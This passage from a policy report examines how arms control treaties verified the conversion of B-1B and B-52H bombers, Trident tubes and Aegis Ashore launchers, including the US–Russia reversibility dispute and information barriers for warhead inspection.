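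GAO advised the Air Force to hold off, and now lists that recommendation as implemented. AirVectors, an aviation history site, also reports that the B-52H never received strakelets. The treaty allowed a mere marking because the B-52 was one of the four existing types for which any external difference was enough. The strakelet is therefore best understood as an identifying mark with an incidental second use. It made bombers easy to count if they had been converted honestly, but it would have done little to prevent cheating.

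### START I adds inspectors

START I made visible differences between bombers more important. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one as eight. Beyond the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, each counted as as many warheads as the largest number of these missiles for which any bomber of its type and variant was equipped. A bomber with only nuclear bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. Both sides wanted this rule to favour bombers, which are slow and so less suited to a surprise attack than missiles.

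START I kept the type rule from SALT II. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all of them were presumed to be, except those that were "distinguishable" and not so equipped. If no such missile had ever been flight-tested from a type, the whole type was exempt.

The U.S. State Department's text defines "distinguishable" as different "on the basis of the totality of functional and external differences". These differences must be observable by satellite or, if the inspecting side thinks satellite observations may be inconclusive, visible during an inspection. The inspecting side's opinion is enough, even if the owner argues that the satellite photographs were conclusive.

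The new definition is looser than the FROD in one respect. It depends on the sum of the differences, so no single feature has to disable the aircraft, and a purely external mark can contribute. START I had one standard for telling two aircraft apart and another, in its rules on conversion, for disabling an aircraft.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* gives the standard for converting bombers. To remove a bomber from the cruise-missile category, its owner had to modify the weapons bays so they could not carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and remove or alter every external attachment joint for the missiles or their pylons, the struts that hold weapons under the wing or fuselage. To make a bomber non-nuclear, the owner had to do the same for all nuclear weapons. Crews then moved the aircraft straight to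 a viewing site without flying it, and the other side had 20 days to inspect it. Like New START later, the protocol set no standard for how hard the conversion had to be to reverse.

START I required each side to keep the three armed categories (long-range nuclear cruise missiles, other nuclear weapons, non-nuclear weapons only) distinguishable within each bomber type. Training bombers and former heavy bombers (unarmed tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and jamming aircraft) also had to be distinguishable. The treaty had a further category for test bombers. The non-nuclear category was open only to types that had first gone to an air base more than ten years earlier, so a side could not build a new bomber, declare it non-nuclear and keep it outside the limits.

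At a distinguishability exhibition, the owner parked one bomber of each category and variant close together, next to one example of each type of long-range nuclear cruise missile. Escorts pointed out the differences on photographs and drawings, and gave inspectors photographs for later reference. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Inspections of Heavy Bombers, Former Heavy Bombers, Long-Range ALCMs* gave inspectors the right to look at the features and measure them with a tape. Inspectors compared the measurements with figures in the treaty's database. The missiles were included because the length of a weapons bay is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know the length of the missile that has to fit into it.

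Inspectors at an ordinary air base had similar rights. The team leader chose which bombers to examine, and none of those could leave until the team had finished. On each visit to a base with bombers that were not supposed to carry cruise missiles externally, the leader could also pick one bomber and one of its pylons, and the escort had to remove that pylon to expose the joint underneath. Removing one pylon per visit took the host little work, but because the host could not predict which one the leader would choose, it had to keep every hidden joint compliant.

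The rules gave the owner some protection by limiting what inspectors could see and measure. Escorts decided where on the aircraft inspectors could measure, and they could cover everything that was not a listed feature. Inspectors had no right to see parts of the interior unrelated to the listed features. For bombers on alert, the rules allowed at most four inspectors for 30 minutes, and they could measure only closed weapons bay doors.

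The negotiators provided for inspecting weapons as well as aircraft. Secretly converted bombers would have needed missiles, and those would have had to be stored somewhere. At bases for bombers without cruise missiles, inspectors could enter the weapons stores and select up to three containers or missiles for closer examination. They could hold a radiation detector against a container, and if it registered something inside, the escort had to open it.

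### The B-1B

The US Air Force planned in 1981 to buy 100 B-1B bombers. START I classed them as bombers with other nuclear weapons, so they counted as 100 warheads, one each. At ten warheads each, they would have counted as 1,000, a sixth of the treaty's allowance.

The chief negotiators, Linton Brooks and Yuri Nazarkin, exchanged letters accepting that the B-1B belonged in the category that counted for fewer warheads, as long as it had certain features. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) lists them. The fuselage has no large vertical blade antenna on top. Under the aircraft, covers close off the five or seven joints on each side where pylons for cruise missiles would attach. The bulkhead between the forward and middle weapons bays is in its original factory position, and all the bay doors are 4.56 metres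 long.

American nuclear cruise missiles of the time were about 6.3 metres long, too long to fit inside the aircraft with the bulkhead in its original place. Moving the bulkhead could make one bay long enough. An inspector with a tape measure can therefore establish in minutes that the aircraft can't carry those missiles inside. But this holds only for missiles of that length. The B-1B now carries non-nuclear cruise missiles about 4.3 metres long, and a nuclear missile that size would fit too. START I covered this gap by requiring each side to exhibit any new type of long-range nuclear cruise missile.

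The antenna, by contrast, helps an observer recognise the version, possibly from above. Nothing in the American statement connects it with launching missiles, and a missile could be loaded without it.

The joint covers caused an argument because the agreed features required "a process equivalent to welding", which the treaty didn't define. By 2004 the United States had replaced the covers and had to explain why the new ones qualified. Mechanics coated the covers and the airframe with metal epoxy, pressed them together, added rivets to the oblong covers and bolts to the round ones, and painted over everything. One joint on each side stayed open because ground crews also used it to jack up the aircraft.

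According to the statement, an inspector would see oblong and round covers. The epoxy that does much to hold them in place would be hidden under the paint. An inspector could confirm that the covers were there but had to rely on an American briefing for how firmly they were attached. To compensate, the United States offered to let the other parties inspect every B-1B at its bases without using up their quota of visits. It also promised to tell them about later changes to the covers, in advance unless flight safety required otherwise, and said that any work to restore the joints would take place at a major repair facility. Using such a facility would have made reconversion slower and easier to notice, but this assurance did not make the work itself any harder.

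The features listed in the letters were not meant to stop a B-1B from dropping nuclear bombs, and none of them did. By 2004 the United States had given the aircraft a purely conventional role, told the other parties, and described the effort it would take to reverse the change. Yet the B-1B was still a nuclear bomber under START I, and an inspector checking the listed features would have found the same ones that a nuclear-armed B-1B had.

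The Air Force later physically converted the B-1, finishing in 2011. *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (Pawlyk, 2017) reports that technicians modified the external attachment points so that nuclear pylons would no longer fit, destroyed the pylons, and cut and removed the wire bundles in the weapons bays that were needed to arm nuclear weapons.

| Feature of the B-1B | What it blocks | What it leaves possible |
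|---|---|---|
| No blade antenna | Nothing, it only identifies the aircraft | Any weapon |
| Covered attachment joints | Long-range nuclear cruise missiles outside | Nuclear weapons in the bays |
| Bulkhead in its original place | The same missiles inside, at their existing length | Nuclear bombs and shorter missiles |
| Modified attachment points, destroyed pylons | Nuclear weapons outside | Weapons in the bays |
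| Removed wire bundles | Arming nuclear weapons in the bays | Non-nuclear weapons |

The wiring does the most to prevent nuclear use, but satellites cannot see it, so it would not have counted as a FROD under SALT II. It became usable as evidence only because Russian inspectors could look into the bays in person. In 2017 they were still doing so once a year, alternating between the two B-1B bases, in South Dakota and Texas.

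These changes are all reversible to some degree. Factories can make new pylons and technicians can run new wires, much as Iran could buy new tubes for Arak. When Pawlyk asked what it would take to make the B-1B nuclear again, Kenneth Vantiger, an arms control analyst at the Air Force's bomber command, answered that "anything is possible with money and time". Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, thought the conversion itself would cost relatively little. The main expense, he thought, would be at least $2 billion to $3 billion to equip the aircraft to get through modern air defences. If he is right, the strongest obstacle to a nuclear B-1B was this expense rather than any treaty restriction. Russia pressed the issue of reversibility less hard over the B-1B than it later did over the American conversions of the B-52H and of Trident submarine tubes.

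In 2017, the Air Force was also preparing to add a non-nuclear anti-ship cruise missile to the B-1B's weapons. Major Jeremy Stover, who worked on the programme, said the Air Force had not physically modified any aircraft for the missile because the change was part of a software update.

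## Converted bombers and missile tubes under New START, and the dispute over reversibility

New START let the Air Force remove a B-52H bomber from the count, much as it did with the B-1B, by making the aircraft unable to use nuclear weapons. The Navy could do the same with a single launch tube on a submarine. The two services converted 41 B-52Hs and 56 tubes. In February 2018 Russia announced that it could not confirm the result for either the bombers or the tubes. The United States replied that it had done what the treaty required. Both governments relied on Part Three of the treaty's Protocol, which contains the conversion rules.

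### What Part Three required

Part Three separates elimination, which had to make a weapon inoperable, from conversion. Conversion only had to make a launcher or bomber incapable of employing the weapons the treaty counted (ICBMs or SLBMs for a launcher, nuclear armaments for a bomber), in a way the other side could confirm. The owner could then keep using it for anything the treaty allowed, so a converted B-52H could still fly and drop conventional bombs.

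Owners had much more freedom over conversions than over most eliminations. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a side that wanted to destroy a solid-fuelled missile, a mobile launcher or a submarine tube had to use a listed method. For converting a tube or a bomber, Part Three listed two procedures and also allowed any other that the owner developed. Under the listed procedures, the owner could convert a tube either by removing parts of the launch system or by reducing the tube's height or diameter, for instance by pouring in concrete, until it could no longer hold the smallest SLBM the owner deployed.

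START I required an owner converting a bomber to change the joints where a pylon meets the aircraft. New START changed one word of this requirement and referred to "external attachments", so the owner could alter another part of the fitting and leave the joint alone.

An owner who devised a new procedure did not have to announce it until around the time the work began, and the work could continue while the Bilateral Consultative Commission discussed any doubts. Drawings and photographs could be enough to demonstrate the procedure in the Commission, and a demonstration on site needed both sides' agreement. The other side had a firmer right to see the first converted item of each type, because the owner had to exhibit it on site whichever procedure it had used.

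After each later conversion, the owner sent a notice of completion, and inspectors then had 30 days to inspect the result. A converted bomber went to a viewing site and could not fly during that period. A submarine had to be available at its base. The treaty did not allow inspectors into shipyards, so they saw the finished tubes but not the conversion work.

Part Three had no rule for the case in which inspectors came, looked at everything they were entitled to see, and left unconvinced.

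### Why the rules were looser than START I's

In July 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev instructed their negotiators to base the new verification system on START I's, but to make it simpler and cheaper. The treaty's preamble repeats this aim and describes a relationship built on mutual trust. Each side also kept the right to choose its own mix of weapons within the limits. A detailed list of compulsory conversion methods would have fitted badly with that freedom.

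According to Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear arsenal who writes on the website Russian Forces, New START left out specific procedures for conversion and elimination partly because Russia had complained about the cost of this work under START I. He presented this as his understanding and cited no document. If he is right, Russia was partly responsible for the loose rules it later objected to.

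Flexible rules also suited American plans. The Air Force wanted to keep flying the converted B-52Hs on conventional missions, and the Navy wanted to keep each submarine at sea with most of its missiles. Cutting off a bomber's wing would have satisfied any inspector, but the Air Force could no longer have flown the plane.

The negotiators did not agree in advance on what makes a tube incapable of launching missiles, so the two governments had to argue about it later. A single list of parts to remove would have been hard to write because the two countries' tubes differ. One reader of Podvig's site pointed out that the tubes for Russia's RSM-54 missile have no gas generators, the part that the US Navy removed. Podvig replied that Russia would have to remove something else.

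### What the Air Force and the Navy did

The Air Force began converting B-52Hs by September 2015 and finished no later than March 2017, according to *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026). Of the 41 converted aircraft, 30 are in the active fleet, 10 are in long-term storage in Arizona, and one was lost in an accident.

The best public description of the conversion work is in a Russian letter of complaint quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Technicians removed the "nuclear code enabling switch" and an interconnection box. They mounted a plate that keeps anyone from simply putting a switch back, removed the cable connectors for this equipment, and capped the ends of the wire bundles. After that, the crew could not arm a nuclear weapon, though the aircraft could presumably still carry one.

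Capping wires leaves them in place, whereas on the B-1B technicians had cut and removed the equivalent wires. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, told Defense News that the necessary wiring was probably still in the B-52Hs and that technicians could reinstall the missing parts.

B-52Hs that can use nuclear weapons also have a pair of prominent external antennas, one on each side of the rear fuselage. Like the strakelets on the B-52G, the antennas help an observer tell the two versions apart, but the parts that matter for arming a weapon are inside the aircraft.

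The Navy converted four of the 24 Trident II missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. A gas generator in each tube produces the pressure that pushes the missile out, and the missile's engine starts only after it has left the submarine. As Podvig understood it, the Navy removed the gas generators from the 56 converted tubes and bolted the covers shut. The submarines then counted as 280 launchers instead of 336, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

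Converting a bomber lowered the US count by only one warhead under the limit of 1,550, because New START counted every nuclear-equipped heavy bomber as carrying one. Conversion had a larger effect under the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, where the 97 converted bombers and missile tubes would have taken up about 12 percent of the total allowed.

### Russia objects

New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018. Russia announced that it had met them, but added that the United States had done so partly by converting Trident launchers and B-52Hs in a way that Russia "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable". The Russian foreign ministry later put the numbers at 56 launchers and 41 bombers.

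Russia also complained that the United States had left four training silos out of its declaration. START I had counted them as training launchers, but the United States now called them "training silos", a category that New START did not contain. It argued that the treaty covered only "full-scale" launchers and that these replicas could not launch anything. Podvig largely agreed, since "full-scale" implies the ability to launch. He thought the matter would be easy to settle, because the Air Force base in Wyoming that had two of the silos had once offered the public a tour of one.

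The tubes and bombers were harder cases. Russia's official complaint was about confirming the conversions, but its underlying complaint, according to Podvig, was that the Navy could reverse them. The United States did not dispute this, but replied that the treaty required a converted tube to be incapable of launching a missile, not that the conversion be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes still could not launch missiles.

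Podvig at first thought that Russia "probably has a point". He took the other side's right to confirm the results to mean that Russia had to agree that the procedure worked. A tube that the Navy could reopen could still take a missile, so he thought it was a non-deployed launcher and counted towards the limit of 800. He thought the Navy should pour concrete into the tubes, or do something similar, if it wanted them out of the count.

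On 18 April 2018 Podvig added a correction. A reader had pointed him to the passage in the Protocol that lists the procedures for converting tubes and allows the owner to use "any" of them, including filling with concrete or removing the gas generator. Podvig conceded that Russia's point might be weaker than he had thought, but he still believed it had one.

His correction settles most of the legal question about the tubes. If the Navy carried out a listed procedure, it is hard to see how Russia could demand a different one from the same list. Another rule in Part Three also supports the American reading. A weapon damaged in an accident left the count if it was disabled beyond repair, which, according to the American analysis, includes cases where repair would be impractically expensive. The negotiators could have applied a similar cost test to conversions but did not.

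Russia's stronger argument rests on the purpose of the cap of 800, which was to restrict a sudden expansion with spare launchers. An empty tube in working order therefore counted towards the cap. A converted tube was also empty but did not count, and the physical difference was a missing gas generator and some bolts. Whether that difference is enough depends on how fast the Navy could replace the generator, and the treaty neither specified this time nor required the Navy to disclose it.

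The argument that conversion is irreversible is weaker for bombers. Podvig thought that converting a bomber is never truly irreversible, because it depends on whether a nuclear weapon can connect to the equipment inside the aircraft. An inspector can see that a socket is missing but can less easily verify that the equipment behind it is gone too. Scappatura and Tanter likewise think that Russia's complaint was about electronics in the weapons bay that inspectors could not test.

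Pouring concrete into the missile tubes would also have had drawbacks. A reader of Podvig's site objected that it would affect the submarine's buoyancy, and Podvig answered that the Navy need not fill the whole tube. For bombers, a government has little reason to cripple an aircraft permanently to meet a limit that will expire decades before the aircraft retires. New START could not last beyond February 2026, even with its one permitted extension, and the Air Force expects to fly B-52s into the 2050s.

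### What the talks achieved

In 2017, before the dispute became public, the two governments considered a joint statement that would have set out their differences without resolving them. They did not issue it, and Podvig did not know why.

Russia's position then hardened. Vladimir Ermakov, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that the two sides could discuss extending New START only after the United States returned to "the spirit and the letter of the treaty". An unsigned Russian letter to American lawmakers was milder. Pawlyk (2019), in *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles*, reported that Russia wanted to resolve both issues before any talks on extension and was open to more inspections. That offer suggests that better evidence might have at least partly satisfied Russia, even if the conversions stayed reversible.

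Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty in February 2021, so Russia did not hold to Ermakov's condition. No agreed solution seems to have become public. TWZ found it unclear what extra steps, if any, the United States had taken on the B-52Hs. Scappatura and Tanter write that Russia was dissatisfied for almost five years, until it suspended its participation in 2023. The talks kept the disagreement from ending the treaty, but they apparently did not produce a better conversion.

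### What it would cost to go back

By 2024 the Air Force had estimated that reversing the conversion of about 30 B-52Hs to restore their nuclear capability would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). In 1982 it planned to spend more than twice as much per aircraft, without adjusting for inflation, to fit the B-52H with strakelets.

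Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, told reporters that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy". He thought mechanics could do most of the work while the aircraft were in the depot for planned maintenance. The depot schedule is usually set two years ahead, so it would need some adjusting.

Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had said that the work would cost a great deal and that the Pentagon was not interested. He may have been counting more than the Air Force, whose estimate probably covers parts and labour but not training crews, guarding more aircraft or buying weapons.

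The supply of weapons would be the tighter limit. Restoring the 30 active aircraft would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs from 46 to 76. Each can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, the only nuclear weapon the B-52 may now use, so Scappatura and Tanter calculate that the maximum load would rise from 920 missiles to 1,520. But the United States has only about 500 of these missiles for its B-52s, enough to fill 25 aircraft. The Air Force could spread the missiles over more bases and have more aircraft ready at any time, but it could not deliver more missiles until it bought more.

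In December 2024 Congress authorised but did not require the Air Force to reconvert the bombers once New START was no longer in force. If the Air Force goes ahead, it must start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. The law does not specify whether the ten aircraft in storage are included. A congressional commission on nuclear posture had urged planning in 2023 for reconverting the bombers and opening the submarine tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

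The U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025) gave the Pentagon $62 million to convert missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines "to accept additional missiles", but barred it from committing any of the money before 1 March 2026, 24 days after the treaty was due to expire. A spending plan from the congressional armed services committees, published by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), assigns $39 million to weapons equipment, $13 million to other Navy purchases and $10 million to operations and maintenance. The plan calls the work "reconversion" and refers to a June 2025 report that had already outlined it.

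The plan does not give the number of tubes. If the money covers all 56, each would cost about $1.1 million, which is seven times the cost per bomber but still very little for a strategic missile launcher.

| | B-52H bombers | Trident tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Number converted | 41 | 56 |
| What crews removed | Code enabling switch, interconnection box, cable connectors | Gas generators |
| What crews blocked | Switch position (with a plate), ends of wire bundles | Tube covers (with bolts) |
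| What they left | The aircraft and probably its wiring | A tube large enough for a missile |
| Price of reversal | $4.5 million for about 30, estimated | $62 million in law, for an unstated number |

Russia was therefore right that both conversions were reversible, and the bombers were cheaper to restore than some American politicians expected. Gunzinger praised the ability to restore them as "a hedge against future uncertainty", which is close to what Russia was complaining about.

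The converted tubes mattered less militarily than the dispute might suggest. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 240 missiles on 12 operational submarines carry about 1,000 warheads, a little over four per missile. At that loading, four more missiles on each submarine would add about 200 warheads. The 400 deployed American Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each but originally carried three, so restoring their old loads would add 800, although some of them would need new hardware first. Podvig wrote in 2018 that the United States could add plenty of warheads with or without the converted tubes.

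### Preventing use and detecting a return

Concrete in the missile tubes would have made converting them back too slow and expensive to be worth attempting. The American conversions protected Russia mostly because inspectors could notice a reversal in time, so inspections had to continue.

Such a conversion can work well with regular inspections. Suppose the Air Force had secretly restored 10 of its 30 active converted B-52Hs, and Russian inspectors could open up three of the 30, chosen at random. The chance that all three would be untouched is (20/30) × (19/29) × (18/28), or about 28 percent, so one visit would have a 72 percent chance of exposing the cheating. If the Air Force had restored only one aircraft, that chance would fall to 10 percent, but one extra bomber would hardly matter. Cheating on a scale large enough to matter would have been risky, even though restoring an aircraft was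 cheap.

The calculation assumes that inspectors visit. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, about three years after the last B-52H conversion, and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty because of American support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within its limits. The following month it stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*).

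The United States had answered the complaint about reversibility by pointing to Russia's right to inspect. Russia then gave up that right, presumably because keeping American inspectors out mattered more to it than inspecting American submarines. But the American answer had been weak from the start, because it applied only while the treaty worked and Russia was also worried about the years afterwards.

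New START expired on 5 February 2026. The same day, President Donald Trump wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend New START. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Russian officials said on 11 February that Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did. In April, Gebara (2026) testified to Congress that the two countries were free of any formal constraint.

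Russia now has to judge from outside whether the United States is keeping to the limits. Restoring 30 bombers and 56 tubes would probably give the United States more than 800 launchers. A satellite might show new antennas on a bomber, if the Air Force fitted them, but it can't show a gas generator under a closed cover. The treaty also no longer forbids either side from hiding such work. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* noted that it was unclear how anyone would verify a voluntary promise without inspections.

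There is little public sign so far that the United States has reversed the conversions. Days after the treaty expired, it said it was considering a larger nuclear arsenal, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). The Air Force command in charge of the bombers told TWZ that it could make the entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President", but the government had not announced a plan to do so.

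The Pentagon also said in February that it intended to use all the defence money from the 2025 law, which would include the $62 million for the tubes, by the end of September 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent*). But in October a naval officer still wrote of 20 operational tubes on each submarine (Howard, 2026, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*). Ordering parts and opening the tubes may take longer than committing the money.

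Howard was more concerned about the Navy's next submarines. The Navy plans to replace the 14 Ohio-class boats with 12 Columbia-class boats that have 16 tubes each, for a total of 192 tubes, 43 percent fewer than the 336 of the original Ohio fleet. Howard complains that the shape of the hull fixes this number for the class's half-century of service. A Russian analyst could take some comfort from the same fact, because the United States can't restore tubes that were never built.

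## When the difference lies in software or electronics: two arms control cases

Software is among the weakest evidence one government can offer another about a weapon's capabilities, because its owner can change it without leaving a visible mark. The shape of a submarine's hull, which can show that the submarine has no extra missile tubes, is about the strongest. Arms controllers faced the problem with software well before anyone proposed inspecting AI. For years, the United States tried to reassure Russia about some missile launchers in Europe, partly by saying that they lacked certain software. Meanwhile, physicists were trying to build a radiation detector for inspecting nuclear warheads, with code and circuits that two rival countries could both accept.

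### One launcher, many missiles

The US Navy's Mk 41 is a block of vertical launch cells set into a warship's deck. A cell can hold a missile interceptor, an anti-submarine weapon, or a Tomahawk cruise missile for hitting targets on land. An observer can't tell which weapon is inside when the hatch is shut.

The United States also uses the Mk 41 on land, at two European sites of a missile defence system called Aegis Ashore. The site at Deveselu in Romania opened in 2016, and the other is at Redzikowo in Poland. Each site can hold up to 24 SM-3 interceptors, according to CSIS's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*. An SM-3 destroys a missile by colliding with it and carries no explosive.

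The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers, so Tomahawks were allowed on ships but not on land. Russia argued that the Aegis Ashore launcher was "practically identical" to the one that fires Tomahawks from ships, as VOA reported, and so broke the treaty whatever was inside it. In April 2017 Russia's foreign ministry called the launchers "undeniably a grave violation", according to the Arms Control Association.

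The American legal answer was strong. The INF Treaty classified launchers by what their type had done in tests, as SALT II did with multiple-warhead missiles. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* points out, a type of launcher broke the treaty only after a banned missile had been fired from one on the ground, and no such missile had been fired from a Mk 41 on the ground. But this answer concerned only past tests, and Russia was worried about what the launchers could do in a crisis.

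To fire a Tomahawk, a crew needs a launch cell, computers that can load a route into the missile, and equipment that connects the computers to the missile. The State Department responded that Aegis Ashore "lacks the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" for this, in a December 2017 fact sheet reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*. The fact sheet added that the land and ship launchers share some structural parts but are not the same launcher. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, conceded that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*.

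American documents did not always help. The US Missile Defense Agency's web page *Aegis Ashore*, apparently written before the system's flight tests, listed the launcher among "the same components" that new destroyers carry. The agency's 2016 fact sheet, also titled *Aegis Ashore*, called the components "similar" instead. The change in wording may have reflected real engineering differences, but a suspicious reader could not check.

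The items on the State Department's list also differ greatly in their value as evidence. Satellites cannot show that a program is missing. The Navy already had the program on its Tomahawk-armed ships, so nobody would have needed to write it, and installing a copy might take hours. President Vladimir Putin concentrated on this point, saying that firing cruise missiles from Romania "only requires software tweaks" and doubting that the Americans told even their European partners which software they were using (Associated Press, *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response*, 2019).

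The Pentagon replied that software was the smaller part of a conversion. According to Truthdig's *Putin Orders Russia to Respond After U.S. Missile Test*, Lieutenant Colonel Robert Carver, a spokesman, said the work would take "industrial-level construction", including major new equipment. If he was right, Russia was protected by the missing hardware, and the missing software hardly mattered. But the public statements named only categories of equipment, not particular parts, so an outsider did not know what to look for.

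Defenders of the sites had two other arguments. According to *U.S. Development of Intermediate-Range Missiles after Its Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, the basing agreements with Romania and Poland allow only interceptors, and fixed, well-known sites would be a poor place for offensive missiles because an enemy could destroy them early. Both are reasons to think the United States would not want to convert the launchers, but they don't show that it couldn't. Russia is also not a party to the basing agreements, so it can't enforce them.

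### The test of August 2019

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the US Navy and a Pentagon office fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and hit a target more than 500 kilometres away. In video of the test, the launcher seems to be bolted to a lorry trailer. "It's indisputable now," Putin said, according to *Putin orders Russia to respond to U.S. missile test* (Isachenkov, 2019).

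The test proved that a Mk 41 can launch a Tomahawk from land. Few engineers had probably doubted this, but Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association said nobody had tried the combination before, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia accuses US of stoking tensions with post-INF missile test*. The launch also seems to have needed neither a warship nor a purpose-built site, so the "other infrastructure" on the State Department's list seems less of an obstacle.

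The test did not prove anything about the equipment in Romania. The Pentagon said that the system it had tested was not Aegis Ashore, and its engineers had given the test launcher whatever software and hardware a Tomahawk needs. Russia still did not know whether the launchers at Deveselu had any of that software or hardware, or how long it would take to add.

Putin also argued that the United States could not have prepared the test in 16 days and must have started work while the treaty was in force. The Federation of American Scientists disagreed, because American officials had announced the test in March and putting an existing missile in an existing launcher "isn't exactly a difficult engineering feat". This is a good defence against the charge of cheating, but if engineers can put the combination together at short notice in California, Russia has more reason to worry about how quickly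 they could do it in Romania.

If the treaty had still been in force, the test would have greatly weakened the American legal position. The rule about tests covered every launcher of the same type, so the two governments would have had to decide, without an agreed list of differences, whether the launchers in Romania were the same type as the one on the trailer.

### Offers to look inside

The United States also complained that a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, flew further than the treaty allowed. Several people suggested that the two sides show each other the disputed equipment. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia exhibit the 9M729 and that the United States do something similar with the launchers in Romania. Russia did display the missile and its launcher in January 2019. It later complained that the Americans had ignored the event, though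 a static display is weak evidence of a missile's range.

In October 2020, after the treaty had ended, Putin proposed mutual inspections. Russia would let inspectors confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return, it wanted inspections of Aegis Ashore to confirm that the launchers could not fire offensive missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

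In January 2022 the United States countered by offering to discuss ways of confirming "the absence of Tomahawk cruise missiles" at both sites if Russia opened two missile bases chosen by the United States (Arms Control Association, *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*, 2022). Romania and Poland would have had to consent.

The American offer dealt with whether a launcher contains a Tomahawk, which is easier to verify than Putin's question of whether it can fire one. An inspector would have to understand the launcher's electronics and code to confirm that it can't fire a Tomahawk. Checking the contents only requires opening the hatch, because an SM-3 and a Tomahawk look very different (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, 2021). This check is reliable, but its result holds only until a crew next loads the cells.

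Acton and colleagues outlined a possible fuller arrangement. The United States would first tell Russia which equipment is missing and support this with photographs and perhaps exhibitions of the California test launcher and a European site. Experts from both countries would then look for what Acton and colleagues call externally observable distinguishing features, which are similar to SALT II's functionally related observable differences. If satellites could see the features, the United States would only have to promise not to hide them. If they were visible only from the ground, Russian inspectors would visit periodically to check that the components were still missing. If the experts could not agree on any features, inspectors would choose some of the cells and look inside.

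If the United States refuses to open the cells, Acton and colleagues suggest Russian cameras at the sites and at least 24 hours' notice before anyone loads or unloads a launcher. The proposal also includes an American promise not to modify the launchers. In all of these cases, Russia would check only physical objects and not software, as it did when its inspectors looked for missing switches in the converted B-52Hs.

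Nobody found out whether this would have worked. On 17 February 2022, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022) called the American version of the inspections "possible to consider", but only as part of a package that included an end to NATO expansion. Russia invaded Ukraine a week later. The Federation of American Scientists had already suspected that no amount of transparency would satisfy Putin, who seemed to object mainly to having missile defences in Europe at all.

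In August 2025 Russia ended its own moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate and shorter range missiles* (2025). More recently it condemned the United States for sending Norway a missile system based on the Mk 41, which, The Jerusalem Post reported, can fire Tomahawks.

Russia also feared that Aegis Ashore's interceptors could shoot down its long-range missiles. This worry would have been much easier to settle, because that ability depends largely on the interceptors' top speed, which a Russian ship with a suitable radar could measure from international waters during an American test flight. The Obama administration invited Russia to make such a measurement in 2011, but Moscow dismissed the idea as "propagandistic". The offer had a great technical advantage because Russia would have used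 its own instrument.

### A detector that neither side trusts

Governments are unwilling to let a rival measure a nuclear warhead with the rival's own instrument. Past treaties mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles and bombers. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves, including those in storage, would need a way to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead. Otherwise a state could present a container of scrap for dismantlement and keep the weapon.

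Warheads give off radiation that could provide the proof. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a good detector can sort them into a spectrum, a count of how many arrived at each energy. The spectrum shows that plutonium is present and what mixture of isotopes it contains. It can also reveal something about the warhead's other materials and how much of them the rays passed through, so the owner won't share it.

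An information barrier, a set of hardware and rules, is meant to solve this. A detector takes the full measurement, a closed box processes it, and the inspector sees only a yes or a no, usually as a green or red light. The box has no port for copying data, and its memory clears when it is switched off.

The computer in the box can test the item for attributes, such as whether plutonium is present and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for weapons. Or it can compare the item's measurement with a template, a stored measurement of another item that both sides accept as a genuine warhead.

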